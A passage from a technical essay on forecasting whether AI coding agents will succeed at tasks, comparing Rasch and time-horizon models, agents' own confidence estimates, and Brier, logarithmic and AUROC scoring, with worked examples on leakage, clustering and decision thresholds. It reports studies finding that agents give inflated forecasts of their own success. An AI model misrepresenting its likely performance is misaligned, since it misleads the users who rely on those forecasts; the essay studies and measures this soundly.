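Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of successes and failures most probable. Suppose that agents with abilities of −1, 0 and 2 attempt a task and only the strongest succeeds. The best-fitting difficulty is about 1.24, because the agents' probabilities of success are then 0.10, 0.22 and 0.68, which add up to the one success observed. A fourth agent with an ability of 1 would have a 44% chance of succeeding. Similarly, an agent's best-fitting ability is the one at which its probabilities across all the tasks add up to the number it solved.

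If all the agents attempted the same tasks, an agent's estimated ability in a Rasch model depends only on how many it solved, not on which ones, so it contains no more information about the agent than its average success rate. The model can predict better than the average only by using differences in difficulty between tasks. It also puts the tasks in the same order of difficulty for every agent, so unlike a measurement layout with several abilities, it can't represent an agent that is good at web code and bad at numerical code.

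This method can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted, because it has no results to fit. If the forecaster assumes a typical difficulty for all new tasks, each agent gets the same forecast on all of them, which is much like using its average success rate. To do better, the forecaster has to run some agents on the new task or predict its difficulty from its features.

### Difficulty from features, ability from parts

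Ge and colleagues predict a task's difficulty in two steps. They first fit a Rasch model to the tasks that agents have already attempted. They then use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, to learn how the fitted difficulties depend on the tasks' features. For a new task, they put the regression's predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability into the Rasch formula.

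They tried two kinds of features. The first is an open language model's embedding of the task and its correct solution. The second is a set of 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 provided 12 of them, such as how much investigation the bug needs and whether the description hints at the fix. GPT-5.4 explored the repository and provided the other three, including how widely the necessary changes are likely to be spread. These ratings resemble ADeLe's demand levels, but their scales are specific to programming.

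Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold:

p = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

Splitting an agent's ability between its language model and its scaffold makes it possible to combine results from different benchmarks, because the same model or scaffold often appears on two leaderboards, while the same agent rarely does. It also makes it possible to forecast how a new combination will perform if the model and scaffold are each already in the training data. On held-out results for tasks and agents in the training data, the split reduced the AUROC by at most 0.005 compared with giving each agent its own ability.

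The study covers four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro have problems in real code repositories, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has command-line tasks. In GSO, the agent must speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed an expert achieved.

### Why the average has an AUROC above 0.5

The baseline forecast for a new task is the agent's average success rate on the training tasks. The table gives the AUROC on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

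| Forecast | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Embedding and ratings | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Rasch model fitted to all results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

A constant forecast for one agent has an AUROC of 0.5. The averages score higher here because the calculation pools all the agents' results. Suppose one agent solves 80% of the tasks and another solves 20% of the same tasks. A randomly chosen success has an 80% chance of coming from the stronger agent, and a randomly chosen failure has an 80% chance of coming from the weaker one. The success therefore has the higher forecast in 64% of pairs. Another 32% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.80 even though the forecasts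 use no information about the tasks.

The 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified should therefore be compared with 0.718, not 0.5. The gain is still substantial, and most of it must come from the predicted difficulties, because ranking the agents by ability gives much the same order as ranking them by their averages. On the other three benchmarks, the combined features add 0.06 to 0.11.

The task difficulties in the last row are estimated partly from the held-out results, so that row is an upper limit on the performance of this kind of model, not a forecast. The features close just over half of the gap between the average and this limit on SWE-bench Verified, and less than a third on Terminal-Bench.

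Ge and colleagues evaluate their forecasts by AUROC, so we can't tell from these gains whether the probabilities would also beat the average on the Brier score. We have reason to expect some overconfidence, because the formula treats the predicted difficulty as exact. Suppose an agent's ability is 2 units above a task's predicted difficulty, which gives a forecast of 0.88. If the actual difficulty is equally likely to be 2 units higher or lower than predicted, the agent's chance of success is either 0.50 or 0.98, which averages 0.74. Forecasting 0.88 instead of 0.74 adds about 0.02 to the expected Brier score. AUROC can't detect this overconfidence if the prediction errors are about equally large for all tasks, because correcting it would move every forecast closer to 0.5 without changing their order. Recalibrating on held-out tasks would probably remove most of the overconfidence.

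### New agents and new benchmarks

When the agent is new but the tasks are not, the natural baseline is each task's average success rate among other agents. On SWE-bench Verified, this baseline has an AUROC of 0.852, and adding the new agent's predicted ability raises it to 0.930. On Terminal-Bench, the same addition raises the AUROC from 0.839 to 0.923. The baseline's AUROC of 0.852 is slightly above the best AUROC for new tasks, even though the average contains no information about the agent being predicted. Other agents' results therefore seem at least as useful as a description of the task, though the comparison is rough because the held-out sets differ.

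Forecasts for a whole new benchmark are much less accurate. With ratings as features, the AUROC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro (baseline 0.571) and 0.743 on GSO (baseline 0.637). The gain on GSO is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.17).

The baseline for new benchmarks is also weaker than it looks, because it is the language model's average success rate in the training data, regardless of which benchmarks it attempted. A model that has mostly attempted hard benchmarks may have a lower average than a weaker model that has attempted easy ones. Item response theory adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks each model attempted, so part of its gain over the baseline may come from this adjustment rather than from the features of the new tasks. A Rasch model that gives every new task the same difficulty would be a better baseline, because it makes the same adjustment without using those features.

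### What is available before the work begins

The designer of a benchmark has the correct solution to every task and the tests that check it. A company deciding whether to give a bug to an agent usually has only the description and the repository. Ge and colleagues measured how much each source adds, this time choosing the 15 most useful ratings at each step:

| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
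|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| With the task description | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| With the repository as well | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| With the tests as well | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| With the solution as well | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The description and the repository provide about 60% of the total gain over the average on SWE-bench Verified and more than 80% on SWE-bench Pro.

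On GSO, however, the description and the repository provide no gain. The AUROC is 0.713 with them and 0.718 with the agent's average alone. A GSO description contains little beyond the name of the function to speed up, so the task's difficulty is hard to judge without seeing an expert's solution.

On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the description is nearly sufficient. But the information given to Claude included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard. A forecaster with a new task from elsewhere would have to judge the difficulty themselves.

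### Brier scores for one agent

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) report Brier scores in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* They used 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. One agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, attempted each task an average of 4.8 times. Al-Haque and Johnson described each task by 54 features that a program can calculate, such as the number of lines the correct solution deletes, the number of files in the repository and the number of pronouns per sentence in the description. They fitted their predictors to 80% of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

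The table shows their results with XGBoost. The outcome is whether the agent solved the task at least once, which it did for 67.5% of the tasks. The skill scores use the constant forecast as the reference.

| Features | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant forecast of 0.675) | 0.219 | 0 |
| Description | 0.214 | 0.02 |
| Repository | 0.137 | 0.37 |
| Correct solution | 0.135 | 0.38 |
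| Repository and description | 0.138 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.129 | 0.41 |

These are large gains over the average. A user is more likely to care about a single attempt than about whether one of several succeeds, and the study's other results make it possible to estimate the Brier score for that too. If the agent succeeds on a fraction *r* of its attempts at a task and the forecast is *p*, the average squared error over those attempts is

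(p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first part of the Brier score averages about 0.123 for the best predictor of success rates, whose typical error was 0.35. The second part, which reflects differences between attempts at the same task, averages about 0.034. The estimated Brier score is therefore about 0.157. A constant forecast at the overall success rate of 59.3% scores 0.241, so the predictor's skill score is about 0.35.

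The second part is small because the agent is consistent. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt and never solved another 32.5%. Chance variation between attempts at the same task therefore accounts for little of the uncertainty, and most of the remaining error comes from differences between tasks that the features don't capture.

Al-Haque and Johnson's second outcome is whether at least half the attempts succeeded. Their baseline Brier score of 0.383 is the score for predicting this outcome with certainty every time. A constant forecast at the outcome's actual rate of 61.7% would have scored 0.236. The best predictor scored 0.147, which is a skill of 0.62 against the published baseline but only 0.38 against the constant forecast.

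In the table, the repository features alone do almost as well as predictors that use the correct solution, but a forecaster may still need the solution for tasks in new repositories. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task, not by repository. With about 29 tasks per repository, most test tasks come from repositories that also appear in the training data. The exact number of files or the total size in bytes can identify a repository, so the predictor may have learned the agent's success rate in each one. That would help a company that keeps giving an agent work in the same repositories, but it wouldn't help with a new repository, which the study doesn't test.

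The description features contribute almost nothing here, whereas the description clearly helped on three benchmarks in the study by Ge and colleagues. A likely reason is that Al-Haque and Johnson measured only the description's length and grammar, while Ge and colleagues used Claude to rate what the task required. Al-Haque and Johnson note that a sentence can be grammatically ambiguous even when any programmer would understand it.

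Like most of the assessors for language models, these predictors estimate no abilities, so the results don't test the structure of a capability model.

### Human time as the only feature

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures agents by their time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human one hour. The horizon comes from a curve that relates success to human time, and this curve is a capability model with a single task feature. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025):

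p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's ability is the logarithm of *h*, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of *t*. Unlike a Rasch difficulty, *t* doesn't depend on any agent's results, so success on a new task can be forecast as soon as someone estimates how long a human would take. Ge and colleagues cite *BRIDGE* (2026) for evidence that difficulties learned from AI results rise in proportion to the logarithm of human time.

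Claude Opus 4.6 provides an example. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the published figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The curve passes through both points if β is about 0.6. For a task that takes a human four hours, the forecast is

σ(0.6 × ln(719 / 240)) = σ(0.65) ≈ 0.66

with both times in minutes. The forecast is only as good as the estimate of human time. METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If the four-hour task really takes one hour, the forecast should have been 0.81, and if it takes sixteen hours, 0.46.

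The horizon is more sensitive to changes in the results than some of the forecasts are. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. Although the change only improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow. The new, steeper curve nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to just over two hours. With those values, the forecast would rise from 0.66 to about 0.69 for the four-hour task and from 0.81 to nearly 0.9 for a one-hour task.

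### Does the time-horizon curve beat the average?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The shortest take a human seconds, and 31 take at least eight hours. With such a wide range, a forecast that uses how long each task takes a human should easily beat one that ignores it.

Three groups have tested such curves on held-out tasks, but all of them compared one curve with another rather than with average success rates:

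- METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and measured the squared error and the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A single slope shared by all the agents predicted better than a separate slope for each.
- Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also left out whole families. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve, and it improved all 12 of their measures, including three versions of the Brier score.
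- Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, a personal project without peer review, reports a held-out Brier score of 0.121 for METR's type of curve and 0.112 for isotonic regression, across 18 language models.

The third result allows a rough comparison with the average. Always forecasting a model's average success rate would score 0.121 if that rate were about 14% or 86%, and worse if it were in between. The 18 models range from GPT-4, with a horizon of about three minutes, to GPT-5.2, with a horizon of about six hours, and most of them probably had success rates between 14% and 86%. The curve therefore probably predicted success better than the average did, but this is inferred from the overall score rather than measured.

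The advantage may disappear in a narrower range of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are roughly equally difficult for AI systems, so human time adds little to a prediction based on an agent's average success rate on tasks of that length.

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* (2025) similarly argues that the horizon may add little information beyond benchmark accuracy. This is essentially correct when all agents share a slope and attempt the same tasks, for the same reason that a Rasch ability adds no information to an average score. Any improvement in the forecasts then has to come from knowing how long the task takes humans.

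Human time also leaves a lot unexplained. If METR's shared-slope curve gave the right probability for every task, agents would get the same result on all their attempts at a task about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that agents did so 83% of the time. So a forecast of 0.66 for four-hour tasks may be well calibrated even if the agent nearly always solves two thirds of them and nearly always fails the rest. Better features could separate those two groups and lower the Brier score considerably.

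Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model allows for this spread. It gives each task its own difficulty, which human completion time predicts only approximately. For a new task, it averages the probability of success over the difficulties that a task of that length might have. The same averaging would correct the overconfidence that comes from treating a predicted difficulty as exact.

### Asking the agent, or watching it work

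It takes less work to ask the agent for its own probability of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested this on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The forecasts below come from agents that judged a finished attempt without seeing the test results.

| Language model | Average forecast | Success rate | Lowest possible Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
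|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the average error. Gemini's average error was 0.55, so its score was at least 0.55², or 0.30. Gemini's forecasts must therefore have been worse predictors than its average success rate. Its forecasts before the attempt averaged 0.99, which implies a score of at least 0.59.

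The averages don't show whether GPT's and Claude's forecasts beat the constant forecast. To beat it despite their optimism, the forecasts would have needed a skill of about 0.6 after subtracting the average error. Al-Haque and Johnson's predictors achieved only 0.35 to 0.41 with the correct solution available, though they did not have the agent's finished work to examine.

*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) instead calculates a failure score using a much smaller language model trained to imitate the agent, which again ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B. On held-out tasks, training the small model this way lowered the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.101 and raised the skill relative to a constant forecast from 0.02 to 0.22.

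The Brier score of 0.101 is lower than the 0.129 that Al-Haque and Johnson's predictor scored with all its features, but the skill is only about half as high. This is because the constant forecast scores about 0.129 on the newer study's tasks, compared with 0.219 on theirs. According to the newer study, the score it gives each attempt is not a calibrated probability, so it is safer to use that score for ranking attempts than for estimating the chance that one will fail.

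## When can a Brier comparison mislead?

A predictor may get the lower Brier score by chance, or by using information unavailable when making a real forecast. Even a predictor that is better overall can be no use to someone whose decisions depend on a narrow range of probabilities.

### How many tasks does a lead of 0.03 need?

In the ten-task example, the capability model scored 0.21 and the aggregate prediction 0.24. To see how much of this lead could be luck, take the difference in squared error on each instance:

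dᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)² − (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here *pᵢ* is the capability model's forecast and *cᵢ* is its rival's. A negative difference means the capability model did better.

| Result | Number of tasks | Squared error, capability model | Squared error, forecast of 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, success | 4 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Easy, failure | 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 | +0.45 |
| Hard, success | 2 | 0.49 | 0.16 | +0.33 |
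| Hard, failure | 3 | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.27 |

The mean difference is −0.03, and the standard deviation is about 0.27. For ten tasks, the standard error of the mean is 0.27/√10, or about 0.085, which is nearly three times the 0.03 lead. A lead usually needs to be at least two standard errors to be taken seriously. If more tasks gave the same mix of differences, this lead would reach that threshold at (2 × 0.27 / 0.03)², or roughly 320 independent tasks.

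Even with 320 tasks, a study would miss a true lead of 0.03 about half the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference with a chosen probability. By that formula, an 80% chance of detecting this lead requires about 630 tasks.

With only ten tasks, the better predictor often gets the worse Brier score. Suppose the agent's true success rates are 80% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, so that the capability model is a better predictor than the average success rate. The average would still get the lower (better) score on about 35% of all sets of five easy and five hard tasks.

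A paired analysis, which uses the difference between the two predictors' scores on each task, matters most when the predictors are similar. The average success rate for each category (0.8 and 0.4) beat the capability model by 0.01 on the ten tasks. Both predictors do badly on the same surprising outcomes, so most of the luck cancels out and the standard deviation of the differences is only 0.09. About 320 tasks would again be enough. Calculating a separate standard error for each Brier score and combining the two would raise that number to about 4,300.

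Running the system several times on each task can also reduce the noise, if its results vary between attempts. On a 164-question benchmark, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the smallest detectable gap in accuracy between two typical language models at about 8 percentage points with one answer per question, and at 2 to 4 points with many answers averaged. But repeated runs would add little evidence about the coding agent that Al-Haque and Johnson studied, which would need new tasks instead, because on 82% of its tasks it either succeeded every time or failed every time.

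### Related tasks count for less

The formula for the standard error assumes the instances are independent. Suppose the 320 tasks are 80 mazes, each in four colours that make no difference to the agent. The test then contains only 80 independent pieces of evidence, and the correct standard error is 0.03 rather than 0.015. The Animal-AI tasks also come in groups of close variants, and benchmark questions about the same text or bugs in the same repository form similar groups.

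Miller's solution is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_g ( Σ_{i in g} (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

where *d̄* is the mean difference and *g* runs over the groups. If the deviations in a group tend to have the same sign, they reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary formula.

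The correction can be large. Miller compared grouped and ordinary standard errors for the accuracy of Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The grouped standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the grouped standard error was only 10% larger. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from the data.

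A cluster bootstrap does the same job by simulation. It draws whole groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test set, then calculates the mean difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the error bar is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient for a skill score, which is a ratio. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, and a standard error 50% too small makes a study look four times as large as it is.

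Neither method works well with only a few groups, which is a problem for claims about new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, so their effective sample size for estimating how well their predictor will do on a new benchmark is closer to 20 than to 16,000.

Repeated splits can also make a comparison look more precise than it is. Suppose a researcher has 100 instances and makes 50 random splits, holding out 20 instances each time. This produces 1,000 test predictions, but each instance appears in about ten of them with the same outcome. Treating the predictions as independent would make the standard error about a third of its proper size. It is better to average the differences for each instance over the splits that held it out, then apply the standard error formula to the 100 averages. The resulting standard error is still slightly too small, because the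 fitted predictors share most of their training data.

These corrections change only the error bar, but the score itself can also be too good. If three colours of a maze are in the fitting data and the fourth is in the test set, a predictor can score well because it was fitted to the same maze. A grouped split prevents this by putting all the variants in either the fitting data or the test set. METR's researchers and Nguyen and Fithian did this by holding out whole families of tasks, whereas Al-Haque and Johnson did not group their tasks by repository. An ungrouped split is the right test for forecasts about repositories already in the fitting data, but forecasts about new repositories should be tested with a grouped one.

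Correlated outcomes also encourage forecasters to gamble. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* about political events that all depend on one election. Suppose an AI agent will either solve all 100 tasks in a family or fail them all, with equal probability. Honest forecasts of 0.5 are certain to score 0.25. Forecasting 1 for every task scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a worse expected score of 0.5. But on a leaderboard with many entrants, the winner will probably be someone who gambled and got lucky.

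### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a forecast uses information about the test outcomes that would be unavailable in practice. It can favour either the capability model or the average success rate.

Researchers often give the baseline an unfair advantage by calculating its Brier score as s(1 − s), where *s* is the success rate on the test set, which nobody knows beforehand. If the tasks are drawn at random from a pool with a 60% success rate, using the test set's own rate instead of the pool's lowers the baseline's expected score by 0.24/n, where *n* is the number of tasks. That is 0.024 with ten tasks, which is most of the capability model's lead, but only 0.0002 with 1,000. In Hoessly's simulations, even forecasts equal to the true probabilities sometimes scored worse than this baseline when the samples were small. The baseline's advantage can be much larger under distribution shift.

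Leakage also favours the capability model if item response theory estimates a task's difficulty from results that include the one being predicted. Suppose four agents each have a 50% chance of success on every task. No forecast made without seeing the results can beat, on average, a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. If we instead forecast each agent's success on a task by the share of the four agents that solved it, each agent's own result makes up a quarter of its forecast. The expected Brier score drops to 0.19, an apparent skill of 0.25 relative to the constant forecast, even though the outcomes are unpredictable. Using only the other three agents' results gives an expected score of 0.33, which correctly shows that the method is worse than the constant forecast.

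This is why the Rasch model that Ge and colleagues fitted to all their results served only as an upper limit. Using other agents' results on a task is legitimate if a forecaster would have them before making the prediction.

Leakage is harder to detect when a language model rates the tasks. Its training data may include a published benchmark, along with the solutions or discussions of which questions AI systems get wrong. Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues give an example suggesting that this date can be wrong. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 said it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting, 15 November. They note that it may have guessed, since people were already discussing the visit in October. They consider a model's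 release date a much safer limit, so the cleanest test would use tasks written after the release of the model that rates them.

### What squared error has to do with decisions

Even if a comparison has none of these problems and one predictor truly has the lower Brier score, the other may be more useful, depending on what people do with the forecasts.

In a simple decision model, a user accepts or refuses each task on the agent's behalf. The loss is *c* if the user accepts a task that the agent then fails, and 1 − *c* if the user refuses one that it would have solved. If the true probability of success is *q*, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*c* from accepting and *q*(1 − *c*) from refusing. Accepting has the lower expected loss when *q* is greater than *c*, so *c* is also the user's threshold for accepting. A user with a threshold of 0.95 considers an accepted failure 19 times as bad as a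 missed success.

A user who trusts the forecast *p* accepts the task if *p* is above *c*. If the agent would fail, this user loses *c* whenever *c* is below *p*. If the agent would succeed, the user loses 1 − c whenever *c* is at or above *p*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives

- ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2 for a failure,
- ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2 for a success.

Whether the task succeeds or fails, the average loss of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice their average loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work from 1966 and states it without the factor of two, which doesn't affect how predictors rank. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) points out that the result assumes users take the forecasts at face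 value. Someone who knew the forecasts were too high could use a different threshold and lose less.

The table shows each user's total loss on the ten tasks when they rely on the aggregate prediction of 0.6 or on the capability model's forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3.

| User's threshold | Accepted using the average | Loss | Accepted using the capability model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | all | 0.80 | all | 0.80 |
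| 0.35 | all | **1.40** | easy | 1.65 |
| 0.50 | all | 2.00 | easy | **1.50** |
| 0.70 | none | 1.80 | easy | **1.30** |
| 0.85 | none | **0.90** | easy | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | none | 0.30 | none | 0.30 |

The capability model is better only for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8. A user with a threshold of 0.85 should refuse the easy tasks, which the agent solves 80% of the time, but would accept them because the model forecasts 0.9. This user would be better off with the plain average, although its Brier score is worse.

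### When the better score belongs to the worse tool

Overconfidence caused the trouble at 0.85, but two perfectly calibrated predictors can also rank differently for different users. Suppose an agent faces four types of task:

| Type | Share of tasks | True success rate | Forecast of predictor A | Forecast of predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 30% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Familiar | 30% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
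| Difficult | 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Very difficult | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Predictor B has the better Brier score, 0.109 against 0.124, because it separates the two difficult types, whose success rates are far apart. It also has the better AUROC, 0.88 against 0.85. But a user who accepts only tasks with at least a 97% chance of success would accept none using predictor B, which never forecasts more than 95%. Using predictor A, the same user could hand over 30% of the tasks and expect 1% of them to fail.

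This advantage barely changes the Brier score because thresholds above 0.95 make up only a twentieth of the range, but those may be the only thresholds that matter for a safety-critical system. The accuracy-rejection curves that Pacchiardi and colleagues use do focus on users with such high thresholds, but they depend only on how the forecasts are ranked.

Medical statisticians have argued about the same problem. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) consider a dangerous but easily treated condition that affects 20% of patients. One test detects 95% of cases but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. The other gives a false alarm for only 5% of healthy patients but misses half the cases. The second test has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, even though missing a case does more harm than a false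 alarm.

Assel and colleagues prefer net benefit, the share of patients correctly treated minus a penalty for those treated unnecessarily. If doctors should treat anyone with at least a 5% risk, each unnecessary treatment subtracts 1/19 as much as a correct one adds. The more sensitive test then has a net benefit of 0.169, against 0.098 for the other. A monitor that signals when a person should take over from an AI system would be a similar case. If failures are rare but serious, too many interventions may be better than too few, and the less useful monitor can have the better Brier score.

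Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the Brier score, restricting it to the relevant thresholds. For thresholds between *a* and *b*, they raise every forecast below *a* to *a*, lower every forecast above *b* to *b*, and calculate the Brier score. They then subtract the score they get by adjusting the outcomes in the same way and using them as the forecasts. Dividing the difference by 2(b − a) gives the average loss per task. For thresholds from 0.95 to 1, the average loss is about 0.013 for predictor A and 0.018 for predictor B, so the ranking reverses.

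The ranking also reversed in their example with real data, which concerns a drug for preventing breast cancer. Guidelines disagree on how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model had the worst overall Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but the best score within that range.

If the score covers only a restricted range of thresholds, forecasts on the same side of that range count the same. For users with thresholds above 0.95, for example, a forecast of 0.3 counts the same as one of 0.9. A researcher could also pick the range that makes a favoured predictor win, so they have to choose it before seeing the results. When the future users are unknown, weighting all thresholds equally is a reasonable default, though *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) argues for unequal weights when something is known about how bad each kind of error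 is.

### Rare failures and the logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score. For a predicted success probability p, its loss is −ln p for a success and −ln(1 − p) for a failure. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, and lower is better. Both scores average losses over thresholds, but *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the logarithmic score's weight on a threshold c as 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5.

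The two scores can disagree about rare failures. Suppose a system succeeds on 99% of tasks, and compare three constant forecasts:

| Forecast of success | Implied risk of failure | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (correct) | 1 in 100 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| 0.97 | 3 in 100 | 0.0103 | 0.065 |

The second forecast understates the risk by a factor of 100, while the third overstates it by a factor of three. The second still has the better Brier score, because 0.9999 is closer to 0.99 than 0.97 is, but its logarithmic score is clearly worse.

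*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) uses a similar example to argue that forecasters should abandon the score. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1/4. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, since the first forecast rules out an event that happens regularly, while the second is only somewhat too high. The logarithmic score gives the first forecast an infinite penalty as soon as the event occurs.

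Suppose the true risk of failure is 10%. A forecast of no risk leads users who can tolerate less than 10% to accept tasks they should refuse. A forecast of 25% leads users who can tolerate between 10% and 25% to refuse tasks they should accept. The Brier score gives more weight to the second group because it covers a wider range of risk tolerances. Jewson's intuition is right if the users who cannot tolerate small risks matter more, as they often do when a failure would be a disaster.

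The logarithmic score's main weakness is how severely it penalizes confident misses. One forecast of exactly 1 followed by a failure makes the total infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Researchers therefore often cap the forecasts, at 0.999 for example, and the cap then determines the penalty for such a failure. Errors in the answer key also affect the logarithmic score more than the Brier score. If a correct answer with a forecast of 0.999 is marked wrong, the logarithmic penalty is 6.9, the same as for ten forecasts of 0.5, while the Brier penalty is about 1, the same as for four. At least two of the five confident misses that Pacchiardi and colleagues printed may have been errors of this kind.

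Neither score is reliable when the test set contains too few failures. A test of 100 tasks with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the reckless forecast of 0.9999 beats the cautious one on both scores. When failures are rare, the number of failures in the test set matters more than the number of tasks.

AUROC uses only the order of the forecasts, not their size, so it avoids infinite penalties but can't show whether a task is above a user's threshold. Flores and colleagues recommend it when the user will accept a fixed number of tasks, such as the 50 most promising, but doesn't yet know the number. For cases where each task is a separate decision, they repeat the statistician David Hand's objection that, even for calibrated forecasts, AUROC amounts to an average loss over thresholds set by the predictor's own forecasts. Comparing two predictors by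 AUROC can therefore mean weighting errors differently for each, although how much each kind of error matters depends on the user, not the predictor.

### Training on one score and judging by another

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, tested whether a predictor that will be judged by a given measure, such as the Brier score, is best trained to minimise that same measure. They used 20 datasets of ordinary tabular data, such as house prices and credit-card fraud. Ten involved predicting a number and ten involved choosing a class. They trained up to 255 versions of tree-based models on each dataset, then trained assessors to predict how well each version would do on each example. They split the data by example, so no example in an assessor's test set appeared in its training set with another version of the model.

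The experiment compared two assessors for each pair of scores. The first learned to predict the target score directly. The second learned to predict a different score, and a formula then converted its predictions into the target score.

Training an assessor on a different score from the target often worked better. On 8 of the 10 classification datasets, an assessor trained on the logarithmic score predicted the quadratic score, which is the Brier score on a reversed scale, better than one trained on the quadratic score itself. For numerical predictions, an assessor trained on a loss that levels off for large errors predicted squared errors better than one trained on squared errors. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that squaring gives too much weight to a few extreme, unpredictable errors in numerical predictions, while the quadratic score gives too little weight to rare confident mistakes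 in classification.

This supports the usual practice of fitting success predictors with the logarithmic score, as logistic regression does, and then comparing them by the Brier score. The support is indirect because the assessors predicted the score of a model's forecast rather than the probability that an AI system would succeed, and the study judged them by how well they ranked the examples. Good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate values after the conversion. For example, if a model is equally likely to give the correct class a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, its average squared error is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. An assessor that correctly predicts the average logarithmic score would convert it to a probability of 0.3 and a squared error of 0.49.

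### What a sound comparison reports

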